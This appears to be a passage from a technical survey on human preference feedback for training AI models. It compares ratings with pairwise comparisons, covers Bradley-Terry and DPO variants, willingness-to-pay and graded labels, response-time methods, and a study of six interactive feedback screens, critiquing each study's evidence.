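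Shuffling the left and right positions matters in an interactive system, where a designer might otherwise keep the current favourite on the left. Suppose the favourite beats its rival 70% of the time on the left but only 50% on the right. With random positions, it wins 60% of comparisons, and its Bradley-Terry utility is 0.41 above the rival's. If it always appears on the left, the gap grows to 0.85, which may lead the system to stop exploring too early.

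*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to correct inconsistent comparisons after they are collected. The method alternates between estimating which answer in each pair is better and how often each annotator picks the better one. It then gives less weight in training to pairs on which annotators disagree. With equally reliable annotators and the method's scaling constant set to 1, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88. This makes sense if disagreement is error, but if a minority has different tastes, the method will treat its members as unreliable and give their votes less influence.

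### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues tested whether rating answers and comparing them lead to the same preferences. They used answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot model. In the human part of the study, 13 crowdworkers rated 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs, each pair answering the same question, and could call the two answers equal. Four people judged each item, and the team combined the judgments of three of them. The team then checked whether the higher-rated answer in each pair also won the comparison.

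The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs judged by humans and 58% of the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 judged both ways. This table shows the human results as shares of all pairs.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: answer 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: answer 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

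Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, while the methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. Ratings produced more ties than comparisons (41% against 31%), as expected when so many answers fall within the top few points of a scale.

Ties explain only part of the disagreement. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Overall, the methods agreed on 40.6% of pairs, not much more than the 33% expected by chance for two sets of answers with the same shares of ties and wins.

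It is harder to say how much of this disagreement comes from the difference between rating and comparing. To measure how well people agreed on comparisons, the team gave half a point when only one side called a tie. By this measure, one annotator matched the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time. Ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, agree 63.1% of the time, so switching from comparisons to ratings changed the results about as much as asking another person to compare. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because combined judgments should be less noisy than one person's. The method therefore probably has some real effect, but "60% disagreement" makes it sound much larger than the study can establish.

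A further test supports the same conclusion. The team had people rate both answers in a pair side by side, then compared these ratings with ratings of answers shown alone. The two sets of ratings implied different preferences for 58% of pairs, although both used the same seven-point scale. Either seeing the answers together changes ratings as much as switching from ratings to comparisons does, or most of the disagreement is noise.

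The team also looked for biases that might explain the disagreement. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, so length was not the cause. Answers were closer in quality when the two methods picked opposite winners, with ratings that differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when the methods agreed. The researchers then asked separate groups of annotators to explain their judgments on 50 pairs. In one pair, both answers were attempts to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, and neither followed them all. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the livelier one, and one of them called the duller answer "kind of boring in comparison". People who rated the answers separately checked them against the rules and gave the livelier answer 2 and the duller one 4. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which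 raters favour dense answers and people making comparisons favour accurate ones. It is therefore safer to conclude that people notice different things when rating than when comparing, not that either method favours a particular quality.

Finally, Bansal and colleagues tested whether evaluating answers by ratings or by comparisons changes the results. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new questions, each reward model selected the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and human judges measured how often the selected answers beat those of an OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.0 percentage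 points and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3.

Each evaluation method favoured the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback, but a difference of 0.7 points on 553 questions is well within chance. This pattern was clearer with a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. When evaluated by ratings, the model trained on ratings won 47.7% of the time and the model trained on comparisons won 42.0%. When evaluated by comparisons, they won 43.9% and 47.3% respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may therefore overestimate the improvement.

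### What later studies add

Each human participant in the study gave only ratings or only comparisons, so differences between the groups could have affected the results. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of judgment from the same pool of practising lawyers. For each of 30 legal tasks, the researchers prompted a language model to write answers at three levels of quality, then tested which method better recovered the intended order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random orders, was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for scores. Comparisons also took less than half the time. But the lawyers scored each answer against a detailed checklist, or rubric, instead of giving it one overall rating, and the rubrics may have missed the qualities that the prompts changed.

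The difference was much smaller for single judgments, where comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time and scores 54%. Combining several judgments averages out some of the noise, which magnifies a small advantage in each one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found that experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them.

Combining judgments can also make ratings and comparisons agree more closely. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports correlations of 0.77 to 0.85 between experts' direct scores for texts and Bradley-Terry utilities fitted to people's comparisons. Ratings and comparisons can produce similar overall rankings even if they disagree about many close pairs.

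AI judges' comparisons can be less robust than their ratings. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave answers features that AI judges like but that do not improve the answers. These features reversed about 35% of the judges' comparisons but changed only 9% of their absolute scores. Seeing answers side by side may make an irrelevant difference more noticeable. People could be vulnerable to the same effect, but this experiment tested only AI judges.

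### Information and time per answer

A judgment with k possible answers can provide at most log₂ k bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

| Judgment | Possible answers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison without ties | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison with ties | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Ranking of four outputs | 24 | 4.6 bits |
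| Slider from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |

Rating four outputs from 1 to 5 provides up to 9.3 bits of information, twice as much as ranking them. Both figures are maximums, reached only if all the answers are equally likely beforehand and the person makes no errors. If 40% of a user's ratings are 5, 40% are 4, 10% are 3 and the rest are split evenly between 1 and 2, a five-point rating provides at most 1.8 bits. Errors reduce the amount further. A comparison of two outputs provides 0.28 bits if the user picks their real favourite 80% of the time, and 0.71 bits if they do so 95% of the time.

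The extra detail in ratings can therefore be worth less than the greater accuracy of comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, compared the two methods in seven experiments. In each, they randomly assigned 100 crowdworkers either to give every item a number or to pick which item in each pair should have the higher number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. For the two tasks without correct answers, judging taglines and judging the relevance of search results, they counted how often people disagreed. The times are medians for the whole task.

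| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
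| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task. This suggests that people compare two items directly, rather than scoring each in their head first. If they did score first, asking for the scores would lose no accuracy. The times do not show how long one comparison takes, because the comparing and scoring versions of a task could need different numbers of answers. Scoring took about 7 seconds per photograph and 66 seconds per paragraph of misspelled text.

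Comparing had its largest advantages in tasks with unfamiliar units, such as judging the frequency of a note or the distance between two cities. People may know which of two distances is longer without being able to estimate either in miles. Comparing reduced disagreement by only 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for search results, the tasks most like judging AI outputs.

Shah and colleagues also asked when comparisons are less noisy by enough to make up for providing less information. They proved that for both methods, the error in the estimated scores grows in proportion to the number of items and shrinks in proportion to the number of judgments. Which method is better therefore depends on the noise, not on the number of items or judgments. However, their bounds are loose, and guarantee that comparing is better only if its noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scoring.

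A large-sample calculation under Thurstone's model gives a more useful threshold when items are close in quality and each pair appears equally often. For the same number of judgments, comparing is better than rating if the noise in each impression is less than about 80% (exactly √(2/π)) of the noise in a rating. If comparisons take half as long, a person can make twice as many, and comparing is better even if the noise in each impression is up to 13% greater than the noise in a rating. When items are far apart in quality, the threshold is lower, because most comparisons have an obvious winner and add little information.

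The researchers tested the trade-off on three of their tasks by repeatedly drawing five workers from each group. For distances, where scoring was far noisier, comparisons gave estimates with about half the squared error (0.168, against 0.330 for scoring). For spelling mistakes, where the two error rates were close, scoring had slightly lower squared error (0.350, against 0.358 for comparisons). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. They recommend a small pilot in which people judge items with known answers in both ways. A designer studying users' preferences has no known answers, but can ask the same users again a few days later and see which kind of judgment they repeat more reliably.

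## Can comparisons show how much better one output is?

The Bradley-Terry model estimates preference strength from how often one output beats another. If A beats B with probability p, the gap between their utilities is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 75% win rate gives a gap of 1.10 and a 99% win rate gives a gap of 4.60. A system that relies on these gaps treats the second as an improvement about four times as large as the first.

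Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that win rates can badly misrepresent how much an improvement matters. Suppose one pair of answers differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. The better answer would win nearly every time in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model would estimate about the same utility gap for both.

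The utility gap is also hard to estimate precisely when the win rate is high. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the gap is 0.23 if the true win rate is 75%, but 1.0 if it is 99%. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that the error of estimates based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the utilities. Most datasets for training chatbots contain just one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to measure a win rate, so the reward model has to infer the gap from the results of similar pairs.

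### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer likes best if it learns only from comparisons between answers. The theorem has four premises:

- The developer has consistent preferences between whole models. Together with two technical conditions, this means that a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the average value of its answers.
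- Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. It records which one the developer prefers, without error, but not by how much.
- Training can produce only some models, such as those close to the starting model. Improving one answer may therefore make another worse.
- The algorithm must choose the best available model for every possible set of preferences and every possible set of available models.

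The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt is a question about a drug dose and the other is a request for a cover letter. Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose, Model 2 writes the better letter, and the models are otherwise identical. Two developers agree on which output is better for each prompt but disagree about how much better it is.

| Developer | Value of the better dose answer | Value of the better letter | Preferred model |
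|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Recruitment site | 1 | 3 | Model 2 |

Both developers would label every comparison the same way, so the algorithm receives identical data and chooses the same model for both. That model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers would label those the same way too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' result concerned systems that have to combine the preferences of people with different tastes. This theorem applies even if a system serves only one developer, because the developer still has to weigh one prompt against another.

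### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that comparisons are not guaranteed to identify the best model, but they still can in many cases. They are sufficient if one model gives the best answer to every prompt, or if training can improve each answer without affecting the others, but they can fail when improving one answer makes another worse.

To see whether such conflicts occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with, which means the model had shifted away from the preferred answer on those examples. Conflicts were therefore common in this run, although the result doesn't show how much harm they did.

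Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to use for each prompt. They prove that for any algorithm, even one with unlimited error-free comparisons, there is some set of utilities under which the best available model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

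Training on comparisons is most likely to discourage a strategy that does well on average but rarely gives the best answer to any one prompt. The paper's example is backtracking, in which a model goes back over its reasoning to look for mistakes. Backtracking makes an answer longer and is often unnecessary, but it sometimes prevents an error. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Pro stand in for a human annotator and choose between two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning questions. It usually chose the answer without backtracking. Training on such choices would discourage backtracking, even if the errors it prevents matter more than the extra length.

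### Can inconsistent choices reveal the gap?

The theorem assumes error-free labels, but real annotators are inconsistent, and how often they pick the better output can indicate how much better it is. Suppose the health service's annotators pick the better dose answer 99% of the time and the better letter 75% of the time. Bradley-Terry gives utility gaps of 4.60 and 1.10, so the algorithm correctly chooses Model 1. This works if the same known formula links value to choice probability for every prompt and there are enough comparisons to estimate the probabilities.

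Win rates don't show how much better one output is if some pairs are noisier than others. Suppose an annotator values the medical correction at 50 points and the spelling correction at 1 point. The two versions of the misspelled answer differ only in spelling, so the annotator's judgment of them has little noise, say 0.2 points. The two medical answers differ in many ways, which raises the noise to 10 points. The gap divided by the noise is 5 in both cases, so both corrections win 99.3% of the time. More comparisons would measure that percentage more precisely, but they wouldn't show that the annotator values one correction 50 times as much as the other.

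Even when noise is equal, comparisons can't show how much better one output is if the formula linking value to win rate is wrong. Bradley-Terry usually treats an output's value as the logarithm of its strength, but Zhao, Dai and Awasthi consider a version in which the value is the strength itself. An answer worth 2 then beats an answer worth 1 two thirds of the time, and an answer worth 200 beats an answer worth 100 equally often, although the gap is 100 times as large. The researchers prove that the worst-case factor under this version grows in proportion to the number of strategies. Both versions fit people's choices equally well, so those choices can't show which is right.

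### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking annotators for their willingness to pay, which economists use to value goods. The annotator ranks two answers to a prompt and enters the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the other. Dollars are equal units, unlike the steps on a rating scale, so an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each.

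The team collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five annotators, using answers from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. Annotators reported that entering an amount made each label take roughly 6–10% longer, but the team did not measure this formally. On a small set of shared examples, annotators agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

If a reward model gives the two answers scores of r(y′) and r(y), and the annotator would pay w for the first, the loss is

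(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

The usual Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but this one is lowest when the gap equals w. The team used the same target in a version of DPO called cardinal DPO and tested it in three experiments.

The first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge whole models. The annotators compared the answers to each prompt, gave their willingness to pay, and said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO was right in 44 and ordinary DPO in 16. Some cases counted as right for both, presumably because the annotator was indifferent.

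This is direct evidence that the amounts contain information the choices lack. However, annotators who had just priced three improvements may have added up the prices to choose a model, which would favour cardinal DPO. The team also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, so the result may overstate the benefit.

The second experiment used exact gaps from a reward model instead of human judgments, and cardinal DPO achieved an average reward 50% higher than ordinary DPO's. Real annotators are much less precise than a reward model. In the third experiment, the team trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the human judgments. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained model favoured the answer that annotators preferred.

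| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

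As the theory predicts, cardinal DPO got about as many pairs right as ordinary DPO, but more of the important ones and fewer of those about style. This evidence is weak because both methods were close to chance on the unweighted pairs and the paper gives no margins of error. The results also varied greatly with β, the setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, ordinary DPO got 50% of the unweighted pairs right and cardinal DPO got 65%, while at 0.25 both got 34%.

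Whitfill and Slocum also compared the gaps each method predicted on new pairs with willingness to pay, and cardinal DPO's squared error was 56% lower. The willingness-to-pay amounts are therefore not just noise, and Bradley-Terry gaps are a poor substitute for them. But this test can't show that willingness to pay is the better measure of importance, because it treats willingness to pay as the correct answer.

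The money was also hypothetical. The team cites research in which people's stated amounts were not very different from what they would really pay, but pricing an answer to somebody else's question is unusual. An annotator may offer little to correct medical advice that only a stranger will read. To make annotators comparable, the team divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. As with standardised ratings, this also removes real differences in how much people care.

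### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A more common way to collect preference strength is a graded comparison, in which the annotator says whether an answer is slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have used these grades to train reward models. The settings below are listed from the strongest grade to the weakest.

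| Method | Change to the Bradley-Terry loss | Example settings |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Subtract a number from the score gap | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling | Multiply the loss by a number | 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | Treat the grade as a probability of winning | 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% |

If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the ordinary loss is 0.13. Adding a margin of 3 raises the loss to 1.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. Multiplying the loss by 3 instead raises it to only 0.38. A soft label sets a target gap between the scores, which is 2.94 for a label of 95% and 0.62 for 65%.

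Meta tried margins when it trained Llama 2. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated margins from estimates of preference strength instead of annotators' grades. These margins helped when applied to all the data, but made little difference on the strongest 10% of preferences, where the gaps were already large.

In all three methods, the developer has to decide how much each grade is worth. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn this from the data with ordinal regression, which adds a second threshold to the threshold model of ties. If the perceived gap exceeds the first threshold, t₁, the annotator calls the preferred answer slightly better instead of reporting a tie, and if it exceeds the second, t₂, much better. With s for the true gap and F for the logistic function,

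P(much better) = F(s − t₂)

P(slightly better) = F(s − t₁) − F(s − t₂)

The software looks for the scores and thresholds that make the observed grades most probable. Suppose the thresholds t₁ and t₂ are 0.5 and 2. An answer with a lead of 1 is then judged much better 27% of the time, slightly better 35%, tied 20% and worse 18%. With a lead of 3, it is judged much better 73% of the time.

Ordinal regression partly resolves the objection about spelling. If annotators always call the corrected answer slightly better, Bradley-Terry counts each comparison as a win and keeps widening the estimated gap. Ordinal regression with these thresholds puts the gap at 1.25, halfway between them. But the top grade has no upper limit, so annotators may call both a corrected drug dose and a rewritten paragraph "much better". The model also measures the distance between thresholds in units of noise, which it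 assumes to be the same for every pair.

The team trained three language models as reward models on two datasets with seven grades, and tested them on two benchmarks that check whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. The main version of ordinal regression beat all three older methods in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, so its advantage at picking the better answer was only modest.

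It was clearly better at predicting preference strength. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When the team fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the older methods, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing among seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time.

Ordinal regression also made smaller errors than plain Bradley-Terry. When it scored the wrong answer higher, the average gap was 0.50, 87% smaller than Bradley-Terry's 3.83. But the two models' scores have different units, and the penalty that keeps the thresholds from growing without limit may also shrink the scores, so part of this difference could be due to scale.

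*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proposed a probability model for labels such as "tied" and "slightly better" before Afsharrad and colleagues introduced their framework, which they call the first principled one for graded preferences. Neither approach can help much if people grade inconsistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs in which people had called one output "much better", because people had repeated their "slightly better" judgments less reliably.

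### Comparing two improvements

Comparisons can show how strong a preference is without a rating scale if people compare one preference with another. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two pairs of answers and asking which preference is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then the gap in quality between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. During training, the method uses the model's current estimate of the smaller gap as a margin for the larger one.

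Whitfill and Slocum's theorem does not apply to this question, because the two pairs can come from different prompts. The health service would say that the better dose answer is the larger improvement and the recruitment site would say that the better letter is, so their datasets would differ. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, an ordering of such differences determines all the utilities except for their zero point and unit. Purely ordinal answers can therefore show how much better one output is, if people can judge the differences.

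Chittepu and colleagues tested the method without human annotators, using AI-generated quality scores to determine which preferences were stronger. A larger reward model rated the trained model's answers above those of ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time. Using the quality scores directly as margins gave 61.3%, a difference within the margin of error. When GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger in a smaller dataset of 5,000 examples, the method scored 62.2% and the version with margins scored 56.9%.

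Choosing the pairs differently raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 71% to 80%. But accuracy stayed just as high when the team replaced the strength labels with random ones, so the gain probably came from the choice of pairs and not from information about strength. These tests also don't show whether people can answer the question well. People would have to read four answers, often to two unrelated prompts, and compare the two improvements.

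### Inferring strength from response times

Because strong preferences tend to produce quick choices, response times may reveal strength without an extra question. Psychologists often describe this link with a drift-diffusion model. While a person compares two outputs, evidence for one or the other builds up at a rate equal to the utility gap, s, plus random noise. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a fixed boundary on either side. If the boundaries are at 1 and −1, Sawarni and colleagues give the formulas

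P(better output wins) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˢ)

average time = tanh(s) / s

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a different unit.

| Utility gap (s) | Win rate | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

When the gap doubles from 3 to 6, the win rate hardly changes, but the average response time halves. Sawarni and colleagues prove that with response times, the estimation error grows only polynomially with the size of the utilities. Their method also did better than one that used only choices in experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with images.

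Response times can also help when a system combines the preferences of different people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding response times to choices makes it possible to identify a population's average utility gap, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The method assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. It worked on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later rewards, but the researchers note that standard datasets for training language models do not record response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that a model can adapt to a new user's preferences from choices and response times, but not always from choices alone.

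Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, needs weaker assumptions because it uses only the order of each person's response times. It fits a Plackett-Luce model to the person's comparisons, ranked from fastest to slowest, with the utility gaps as the items' scores. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ and s₂, where the person answered the first one faster, the probability is

eˢ¹ / (eˢ¹ + eˢ² + 1) × eˢ² / (eˢ² + 1)

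The 1 stands for an artificial item with a score of zero. The method always ranks this item last so that the preferred output in each comparison gets the higher utility. With a single comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to reach the same performance. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers with four judgments of each pair. They evaluated the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2. Ranking comparisons by response time worked poorly. They suggest that this was because the annotators also had to grade and explain their choices, which added to the recorded times. Ranking comparisons by the annotators' stated grades, slight or clear, improved the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Ranking them by how many annotators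 agreed improved it by 3.0 points.

Agreement between annotators is a win rate, so it has the same weakness as Bradley-Terry. All four annotators would probably agree about both the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice. Response times could make the spelling mistake look more important than the dangerous advice, since an annotator can spot a spelling mistake at a glance but may need several minutes to check a drug dose.

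## Which measure works better when a user steers a system live?

A person tuning a summariser or photo editor gives perhaps a few dozen judgments before stopping, so a slow or confusing screen does more harm than it would in a large labelling project. In a paper written in 2022 and published in 2026, Ou and colleagues tested six feedback screens on two tasks, summarising news articles and adjusting the colours of photographs.

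### Six screens

The team classifies feedback screens by how many outputs the user judges at once and by what the answer contains: a rating, an order without ties, an order with ties, or a mixture of rating and order. The classification depends more on the question put to the user than on the screen's layout. A screen that shows two images is still pointwise if the user only estimates how far one is from the other. Picking one favourite from a gallery counts as a ranking that doesn't specify the order of the rest. The team built six screens from this classification.

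| Screen | What the user does | Signal tracked over the session |
|---|---|---|
| Single slider | Rates one output | Rating |
| Pair | Picks the better of two or calls them equal | Utility |
| Several sliders | Rates four outputs on separate sliders | Rating |
| Forced ranking | Orders four outputs without ties | Utility |
| Ranking with ties | Orders four outputs, some of which may share a rank | Utility |
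| Hybrid | Places four outputs on five levels, from "Terrible" to "Excellent" | Both |

On the hybrid screen, the user drags a block for each output onto a level. Two blocks can share a level, and levels can stay empty. A user who puts A on "Excellent", B and C on "Good" and D on "Terrible" has ranked the four outputs and also shown that D is far behind. The pure ranking screens remove such gaps. If the user puts one output in first place and another in fourth, the software moves the fourth-place output up to second.

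All six screens had an "I don't know" option and an "I'm satisfied" button. The utility was the optimiser's posterior mean. For the hybrid's ratings, the team scored "Terrible" as 0 and "Excellent" as 100.

The team recruited 635 people online and kept 360, excluding those who answered implausibly fast or gave inconsistent personal details. Each combination of screen and task had 30 participants, who each used one screen for three articles or three photos. For photos, the optimiser adjusted brightness, contrast, saturation, colour temperature and tint. The first four rounds used almost random settings, and nobody could go beyond 20 rounds.

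### Time per round

Users judged pairs fastest. Converting the coefficients of the team's statistical model into seconds gives about 67 seconds per round of summaries with the hybrid and 40 with pairs. For photos, it gives 22 seconds with the hybrid and 7 with pairs. Users went through a similar number of rounds on both screens, about 7 per article and 9 per photo, so an article took roughly seven and a half minutes with the hybrid and less than five with pairs.

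A hybrid round covers four outputs, though, and a pair covers only two. Per output, pairs were no faster for summaries, which took about 18 seconds each with the hybrid and 19 with pairs. But pairs were significantly faster for photos, at 3.4 seconds each against 5.5, according to Ou and colleagues' results table. Their conclusion that pairs are no faster per output therefore holds only for summaries. People can compare two photos at a glance, but they have to read a summary with either method.

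Users of the single slider went through more rounds than users of pairs or several sliders, which the team counts against the single slider. But the number of rounds alone is an unfair measure of how efficiently people used each screen, because single-slider users judged only one output per round. After the four opening rounds, the optimiser had four judged outputs to learn from with the single slider, eight with pairs and 16 with the other screens.

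### Ties and "I don't know"

The hybrid produced the most ties. Its users put about 7 pairs of outputs per article on the same level, compared with about 3 ties for ranking with ties and 2 for the pair screen. Ou and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the hybrid seems to make indifference easier to express.

The raw tie counts exaggerate the difference between hybrid and pair users. Four outputs form six pairs, so a hybrid user had about 40 chances to declare a tie per article, while a pair user had about 7. Pair users declared a tie in about a quarter of their chances, and hybrid users in about a sixth.

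Users of the hybrid screen still tied summaries more than twice as often as people who ranked with ties allowed, but they may have preferred one of two summaries they put on the same level. Suppose a user considers summaries B and C both good but slightly prefers B. The user has to put both on "Good" or move one to a level that doesn't describe it. The study did not test how often users tied summaries for this reason.

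People ticked "I don't know" about once per article with the forced ranking and about once in seven articles with the hybrid. People who couldn't declare a tie probably used "I don't know" instead. A screen that doesn't allow ties can therefore make indifference look like an incomplete preference.

The same confusion can arise with a slider. The team compared how often people set the slider to its midpoint with how often they ticked "I don't know", and found no significant difference. They took this as support for earlier work in which people treated the two alike. But the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by only about 1.6 to 1. Even equal frequencies would not show that people mean the same thing by the two answers.

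Their advice to provide separate controls for "equally good" and "I don't know" is sensible even without that result, because an optimiser could use the two answers differently. It might stop exploring an area where outputs all seem equal. It might avoid an area the user cannot judge, or explore it further if the aim is to find new ideas. In this study, however, the optimisers for the pair and ranking screens discarded both answers.

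### Did the hybrid produce better results?

Ou and colleagues report that the hybrid screen beat every other screen on both tasks. They compared it on ratings with screens that collected ratings, and on utility with screens that collected comparisons. Their results table supports this claim for photos, where every difference favours the hybrid and is statistically significant.

For summaries, the hybrid's ratings were significantly higher than those for the single slider (p = 0.012), but not those for several sliders (p = 0.169). Its utility was not significantly higher than that of either ranking screen (p = 0.78 and p = 0.39). The coefficient for pairs was +0.229, which puts pairs ahead of the hybrid.

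There is also reason to doubt the lead for photos. *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, gives a straight line for each screen that describes how the signal changed over a session. Both signals are on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the published coefficients with the gaps between these lines. A negative number means the rival screen was below the hybrid.

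| Task and signal | Rival screen | Published coefficient | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, rating | Single slider | −0.078 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| | Several sliders | −0.042 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Photos, rating | Single slider | −0.123 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| | Several sliders | −0.183 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Summaries, utility | Pair | +0.229 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| | Forced ranking | −0.007 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
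| | Ranking with ties | −0.024 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Photos, utility | Pair | −0.170 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| | Forced ranking | −0.061 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| | Ranking with ties | −0.062 | −0.07 | +0.07 |

In nine of the ten rows, the published coefficient is within 0.02 of the gap at the start of the session. Neither the paper nor the thesis comments on this. The statistical model probably gave each screen its own slope, so its coefficients would compare the screens at the start. Everyone was looking at almost random settings then, so no screen could have helped the optimiser yet. By the end of the photo sessions, the hybrid had the highest ratings but the lowest utility.

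The early lead in ratings may come from the wording of the scales. The sliders ran from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", while the hybrid's levels ran from "Terrible" to "Excellent". An ordinary photo could easily get 50 on one scale and 75 on the other.

The gaps in utility are even harder to interpret, because each user's utilities come from a separate fit and have no common zero or unit. The four lines for summaries have very different slopes, but their session averages all lie between 0.47 and 0.50, as we would expect if the software scaled each set of utilities separately. There is therefore little reason to compare their levels.

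When users judged summaries in pairs, the inferred utility fell from 0.58 to 0.39 over the session, while it rose on all three ranking screens. Discarded ties may partly explain the fall. About a quarter of the pair rounds for summaries ended in a tie and gave the optimiser no information. For photos, only about one pair round in 16 ended in a tie, and utility rose from 0.22 to 0.64. The study did not test this explanation.

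### Two signals from the same judgments

The hybrid allows a more direct comparison of ratings and utilities because both come from the same people and the same answers. The table shows the start and end of each fitted line.

| Task | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.53 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.70 |
| Photos | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.37 to 0.59 |

Ratings and latent utilities both rose on both tasks. However, ratings rose more than twice as much for photos as for summaries, while utilities rose about twice as much for summaries as for photos.

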